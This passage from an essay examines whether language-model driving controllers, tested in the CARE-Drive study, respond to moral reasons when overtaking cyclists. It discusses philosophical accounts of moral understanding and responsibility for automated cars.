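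The short answers also have problems. They almost never led to overtaking when there was a car behind, even though a car behind hardly makes passing more dangerous. They rarely led to overtaking when there was an oncoming car, however far away it was. The model may have been following something close to a crude rule to pass only if the description mentions no other vehicle.

A car behind also made overtaking less likely when the opposite lane was empty, but more likely in the main experiment, where another car was approaching. Drivers waiting behind might be a reason to overtake, since the car is holding them up, but surely a better reason when the opposite lane is clear.

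A manufacturer could fix the answer length, so that passengers would never notice its effect, but it would have to decide which setting was right. Unlimited answers took between 17 and 20 seconds on average, longer than any time to collision in the experiment, while short ones took 4 to 6 seconds. Suryana and colleagues used short answers when they connected the model to a moving car in a simulator. The car stayed at the cyclist's speed while it waited for each decision, overtook when the road was empty, and stayed behind when another car was coming. This was sensible, but in the main experiment the same setting almost never led to overtaking, even with 8.5 seconds to spare.

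### Reasons or permission?

The jump from 0 to 30 overtakes shows that the added text changed the decision. Suryana and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to human reasons, though they don't claim that it uses those reasons internally. A simpler explanation is that the text permitted the model to break the law. The basic prompt didn't mention any circumstances in which an automated car might cross a solid line. The longer one listed legality as one of several considerations to weigh, which could be enough to make a model that otherwise always obeys traffic rules cross the line.

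This would also explain much of the main experiment. If a model had permission to cross when it was safe, its decisions would depend heavily on the oncoming car, and time to collision had the largest effect of any fact about the scene. Its decisions wouldn't need to depend on how late the passenger was or how long a car had been following the cyclist. These were supposed to be the reasons for breaking the rule, yet neither made overtaking more likely. The main evidence against this explanation is that the car behind did make overtaking more likely, at least when there was oncoming traffic.

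*CARE-Drive* can't distinguish between the two explanations because its prompts contained either all 13 reasons or none. One test could be a prompt that said only "you may cross the line when it is safe". If GPT-4.1 still overtook 30 times out of 30, the other reasons weren't needed for that result. Another prompt could keep all 13 reasons but rank the law above efficiency and comfort. A model that follows the content of the reasons should then stay behind again.

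The choice of prompt adds to the uncertainty. Suryana and colleagues selected the prompt that most often produced the answer they attributed to the experts, so the model's agreement with the experts is partly a result of that selection. They acknowledge this and note that different wording might change the results.

The models were also old by the time the study appeared. Suryana and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 was available but that cost and limited access kept them from using it. Newer models may handle short answers better, and repeating the test would show whether they do. The scenes were simple too. The car behind and the passenger's hurry appeared only in the written description, so the model didn't have to notice the car on a street or recognize the hurry from a passenger's spoken request.

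The experiments on GPT-4.1 and on the Alpamayo models tested different things but lead to similar practical advice. A language model can suggest when to pass a cyclist, and its explanation may help engineers find mistakes. The minimum gap and the check for oncoming traffic should be constraints in a separate part of the controller, where the wording of a prompt can't change them.

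## Can a controller have moral understanding, and does it need it?

A language model can generate the explanation that a car should stay behind a cyclist because a close pass could kill him. If a learner driver gave the same explanation, her instructor would probably conclude that she understood why close passes are wrong. It is harder to say what would justify that conclusion about a car, or how the cyclist would benefit if the car did understand.

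### More than the right answer

The philosopher Alison Hills published an influential account of moral understanding in 2009. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, describes moral understanding on this account as a set of abilities that involve the reasons why something is right or wrong. The table shows these abilities in a driver who understands that it is wrong to pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, because the cyclist may wobble into the car.

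| Ability | What the driver can do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She sees the point when her instructor describes a cyclist swerving round a pothole |
| Explain it in her own words | She can tell her son why she is waiting |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Told that cyclists wobble, she concludes that she shouldn't pass so close |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that engines frighten horses, she concludes that she should give a rider plenty of room |
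| Get from the verdict to the reason | Told that a close pass was wrong, she mentions the danger to the cyclist and not her paintwork |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that she passed a horse too fast, she works out that it might have bolted |

Three drivers could each leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of room for different reasons, and an observer could not tell them apart. The first was just told to by her passenger, so she has only a correct judgement about this cyclist. The second has memorised the rule "1.5 metres for cyclists". The third understands why cyclists need room.

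On the next street, a cyclist is riding over ice. The driver with the rule passes him at 1.5 metres, while the driver who understands stays behind because the cyclist could fall further than that. Later, a cyclist stands behind a crash barrier a metre from the lane. The driver with the rule stops, and the driver who understands carries on. Someone could add rules about ice and barriers, but the driver who understands handles both cases without them.

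Hills developed her account in a debate about moral testimony, which means accepting a moral view because someone else holds it. In her example, Eleanor believes only on a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses the idea that people should instead try to gain and use moral understanding, which she considers vital to being a good person and to acting in a way that deserves moral credit.

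A controller that follows an engineer's rule is in a similar position to Eleanor. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding matters for virtue, but objects that this doesn't show relying on reliable testimony is bad. The objection is more convincing for a car than for a person, since a car has no character to improve. A car that follows a good rule will still give the cyclist enough space.

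Other philosophers think moral understanding involves more than Hills allows. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines it as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters. A driver who has had a lorry brush past her while she was cycling may have learned something that no instructor could tell her. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* argues that grasping reasons isn't enough to make someone an authority on what she should do. Both views set a higher standard for a machine. Hills's list is more useful to an engineer, who can at least test each ability.

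### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two arguments against autonomous weapons. Both also bear on cars, which can kill people too. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog commentary on their paper, sets out the first argument like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
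2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy argued that people judge each case by its particular features rather than by general principles. Even some philosophers who believe in principles think applying them takes judgement.

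It is hard to write a complete rule for passing cyclists. A designer might start with 1.5 metres, then add more for ice, less for a barrier, and adjustments for children and strong winds. She could replace the list with "leave enough room for the conditions", which has no exceptions, but then the car has to judge how much room is enough.

The first premise is weaker. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* points out that a machine can learn from many examples without anyone writing down the principles. It also mentions emulating a human brain in a computer, a technique still at an early stage. Language models have since strengthened the point about learning. The models in *CARE-Drive* received their 13 reasons in ordinary words, without a formula for combining them.

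The argument also seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. McDowell and Dancy deny that people can state moral judgement as a set of principles. A computer needs only a procedure it can run, such as a trained network, which is made of millions of numbers and has no principles that anyone could read out. If "codifiable" means that people can state the principles, the first premise is false. If it means that a machine can run the procedure, McDowell and Dancy haven't shown that the second premise is true.

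Purves and colleagues also defend their view by suggesting that moral judgement may require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They don't choose between these, but believe that no programmed machine could have any of them. In a later paper, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) discuss the plausible claim that robots will lack other capacities that people rely on, such as empathy. If moral judgement does require consciousness, the conclusion may hold for every future machine, but that is a large claim about both morality and minds. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* reasonably warns against saying what is impossible in principle for artificial intelligence.

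None of this shows that a learned system judges well. The image classifier that relied on snow also learned from examples, and in *CARE-Drive*, asking for a short answer changed whether the car overtook. Another drawback of learning is that a regulator can't read a network and object to a line in it, as they can with a rulebook.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other argument would apply even to a machine that always made the correct choice. Purves and colleagues hold that whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. They think acting for a reason involves something like believing that a consideration favours the act, or having that consideration in mind, and that a machine can do neither.

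Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopathic soldier who doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it, though he isn't cruel. He joins an army defending his country against invasion, follows orders well, and obeys the rules about whom he may attack. They think that anyone who is uneasy about sending him into battle should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

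A similar driver might leave cyclists plenty of room only because she doesn't want to scratch her car. People would think less of her if they knew, though the cyclists would be just as safe.

The demand for right reasons comes from just war theory, where it traditionally applies to the decision to go to war. Purves and colleagues extend it to everything a soldier does in battle. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that this is justified. Commanders bear the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough for them to have the right intention. The demand is even weaker on the road, where the law mostly regulates how people drive and doesn't require them to care about cyclists to get a licence.

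The claim that machines can't act for reasons depends on what acting for a reason means. If it only means responding correctly when the relevant facts change, a car could do it, and engineers could test for it. If it requires a belief or a conscious thought, tests of the car's driving can't settle the question, because people disagree about whether any machine could have either.

Purves and colleagues hoped that their argument wouldn't rule out driverless cars. They treated cars differently from weapons because people build cars for peaceful purposes and because cars rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki replies that weapons can also have a good purpose, such as ending a just war sooner, and that nobody has said how many lethal decisions are too many. The second reason is especially doubtful because a car divides small risks of death between people every time it overtakes, even if it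 seldom has to choose whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept that their distinction may fail and that perhaps "no autonomous system could meet this bar".

#### Does the cyclist care?

Purves and colleagues think a machine's lack of right reasons counts against letting it make such decisions, but that other considerations, including fewer mistakes, can outweigh this. They distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, making the wrong moral judgement, and carrying out a sound decision badly, for example by acting too late. A machine that is worse than people at moral judgement could therefore still be better overall.

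*Should We Stop Killer Robots* gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene. A machine without moral judgement picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone at risk of being wrongly targeted should prefer the soldier.

Cyclists could say the same about cars, provided the 5% also holds in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a human driver passes too close 20% of the time everywhere, while a car does so 5% of the time in familiar situations and 60% in unfamiliar ones. The car is still better overall unless more than about 27% of its encounters are unfamiliar. But its mistakes would disproportionately affect people its designers hadn't thought about, such as someone in a wheelchair on a road without a pavement.

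Schieman, discussing robot soldiers, observes that people who break the laws of war are nearly always able to understand them. That ability matters on the road too, because a driver who has passed a cyclist too closely can see what she did wrong and apply the lesson to horses as well. Moral understanding is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about results, because it gives a reason to expect decent behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

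#### Borrowed reasons

A car's behaviour might also express someone else's reasons. Dombrovszki objects that the comparison with the sociopath ignores the intentions of the people who develop these machines. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about the robots of the near future, which "inherit their goals from us" rather than choosing their own principles. A parent who fits a stair gate is protecting her child even while she is asleep, and the gate doesn't need to have the right reasons. Similarly, a designer who sets a minimum gap to protect cyclists is protecting them when the car keeps that gap.

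The comparison works only for dangers that the designer foresaw. It works less well for a learned system, because the designer may not know what the system learned from its examples. One solution is to restrict where the machine operates. *A case for "killer robots"* reports Burri's (2018) reply that a robot needn't be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make an action permissible. The equivalent for an automated car might be to restrict it to motorways without cyclists.

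AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues, by contrast, that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. These positions are compatible, because people can do more of the moral thinking beforehand when a machine faces fewer kinds of situation. A Level 4 shuttle on a fixed route can probably manage without moral understanding, while the case for needing it is strongest for a Level 5 car.

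### Representing, conforming and understanding

"The car takes account of its driver's morals" could mean that the car represents her moral view, acts in line with it, or understands it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The car represents her view | It stores the information that she thinks crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist is wrong | It predicts her moral judgements in new cases |
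| The car acts in line with her view | It stays behind the cyclist | It still does so when the traffic, the weather or the wording of a prompt changes |
| The car understands her view | It can work out why crossing is wrong and when it wouldn't be | Its verdicts, explanations and driving all change correctly when the reasons change |

A kerb helps keep cars off the pavement without representing the view that they should stay off it. A car could also represent its driver's view without acting on it. If she thinks cyclists deserve to be frightened, a well-designed car might use that fact to predict when she will grab the wheel, but it shouldn't help her frighten them.

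To show that a car represents a driver's moral view, engineers need to know more than her habits. She may stay behind cyclists because she respects the solid line, or because she is afraid of oncoming traffic. Engineers could ask her whether crossing the line is wrong when she can see a kilometre of clear road. If she still thinks it is, the rule matters to her. A system that has learned only her habit can't tell these reasons apart. The models of Moral Machine voters came closer to representing moral views because they predicted people's judgements, though only about who should die in a crash.

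Evidence that a car acts in line with a view comes from its driving, including in conditions its designers didn't choose, and its explanations are irrelevant here.

Understanding is the hardest to test. Language models have made the claim more plausible than it was in 2015, because they can write answers that seem to show most of the abilities on Hills's list. But in a car, the answers also have to match the driving. In one of the scenes described earlier, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while its path stayed roughly the same, so its explanation shouldn't count as evidence of understanding.

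A better test would use pairs of scenes. In one pair, the gap is the same but the road is dry in one scene and icy in the other, which should change the decision. In another pair, only the colour of the cyclist's jacket differs, and in good light the decision should stay the same. The engineers would check the verdict, the explanation and the trajectory each time, and would include some situations absent from the training data. A system that passed could reasonably be said to have the abilities Hills describes, though this wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks moral understanding requires experience.

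Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why asking the system isn't enough. They discuss AI agents, which pursue goals through many steps with little supervision, using an email assistant as their example. A manager can ask a human subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding by talking it through. With an AI agent, that conversation isn't guaranteed to change the dispositions behind its behaviour. Baum and colleagues conclude that people have to make their plans and values explicit before the agent starts work.

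### Who has to understand?

The tracing condition requires a person, not the car, to have moral understanding. Someone who designs or uses the car must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept someone who is "in the position to understand" these things. This must mean more than that the information exists somewhere, since a driver who could in theory read her car's source code is hardly in a position to understand the car.

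#### The driver who supervises

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, which its manufacturer advertises. The driver must stay alert and take over on request, but the car doesn't check whether she is alert. It requests a takeover by showing a message and sounding a loud alarm.

She probably knows that close passes are wrong. (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a supervisor who didn't understand traffic rules would fail the tracing condition.) But the advertising may have led her to overestimate how well the car copes with weaving cyclists. She may also be unable to act in time. If the car is 16 metres behind the cyclist and gaining on him at 8 metres per second when the alarm sounds, she has two seconds to look up, see him, decide what to do and steer.

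She had more control before the trip, when she could have left the system off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case in aviation. Airliners have a collision avoidance system, and in a split-second emergency the pilot should normally let it act, although he can override it. His main responsibility is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and then can't prevent a collision, he may be responsible for it.

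But a pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they let him down, responsibility may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make it possible for users to carry out such checks without too much difficulty. For a car, this could mean telling buyers plainly which situations it handles badly and training them to recognise these. A driver could then fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning about cyclists, but not if they never received it.

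#### The designer who isn't there

A designer has time to think, access to test results and the power to change the software. She can set a minimum gap or keep the system off streets where it performs badly. She will never see this particular cyclist, but the tracing condition doesn't require her to.

An individual programmer has limited knowledge of the system and limited control over it. Dombrovszki notes that programmers work in teams whose members rarely understand how the whole system works, that they can't predict everything a learning algorithm will do, and that their code may end up in another product without their knowledge. The person who knows about a fault may therefore have no say over where the car operates.

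Baum and colleagues propose a way to make such a role workable. A person sets the system's rules, limits and values beforehand and specifies when it must call on a human. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. Under what they call *strict moral answerability*, she has to answer for the results even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

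They also list four places where the process can break down, each of which points to a different person or task. Specification fails if, for example, nobody said how the car should treat horse riders. Translation fails if a programmer measured the gap from the door instead of the mirror. Compliance fails if the planner broke the limit, and inspection fails if nobody read the records of earlier close passes.

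A designer is thus better placed than a supervising driver to meet the tracing condition, but only if her employer gives her the means. She needs to have seen the results on weaving cyclists, to understand what a close pass can do to someone, and to have the authority to stop a release. If she knows about the fault but can't delay the launch, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the crash.
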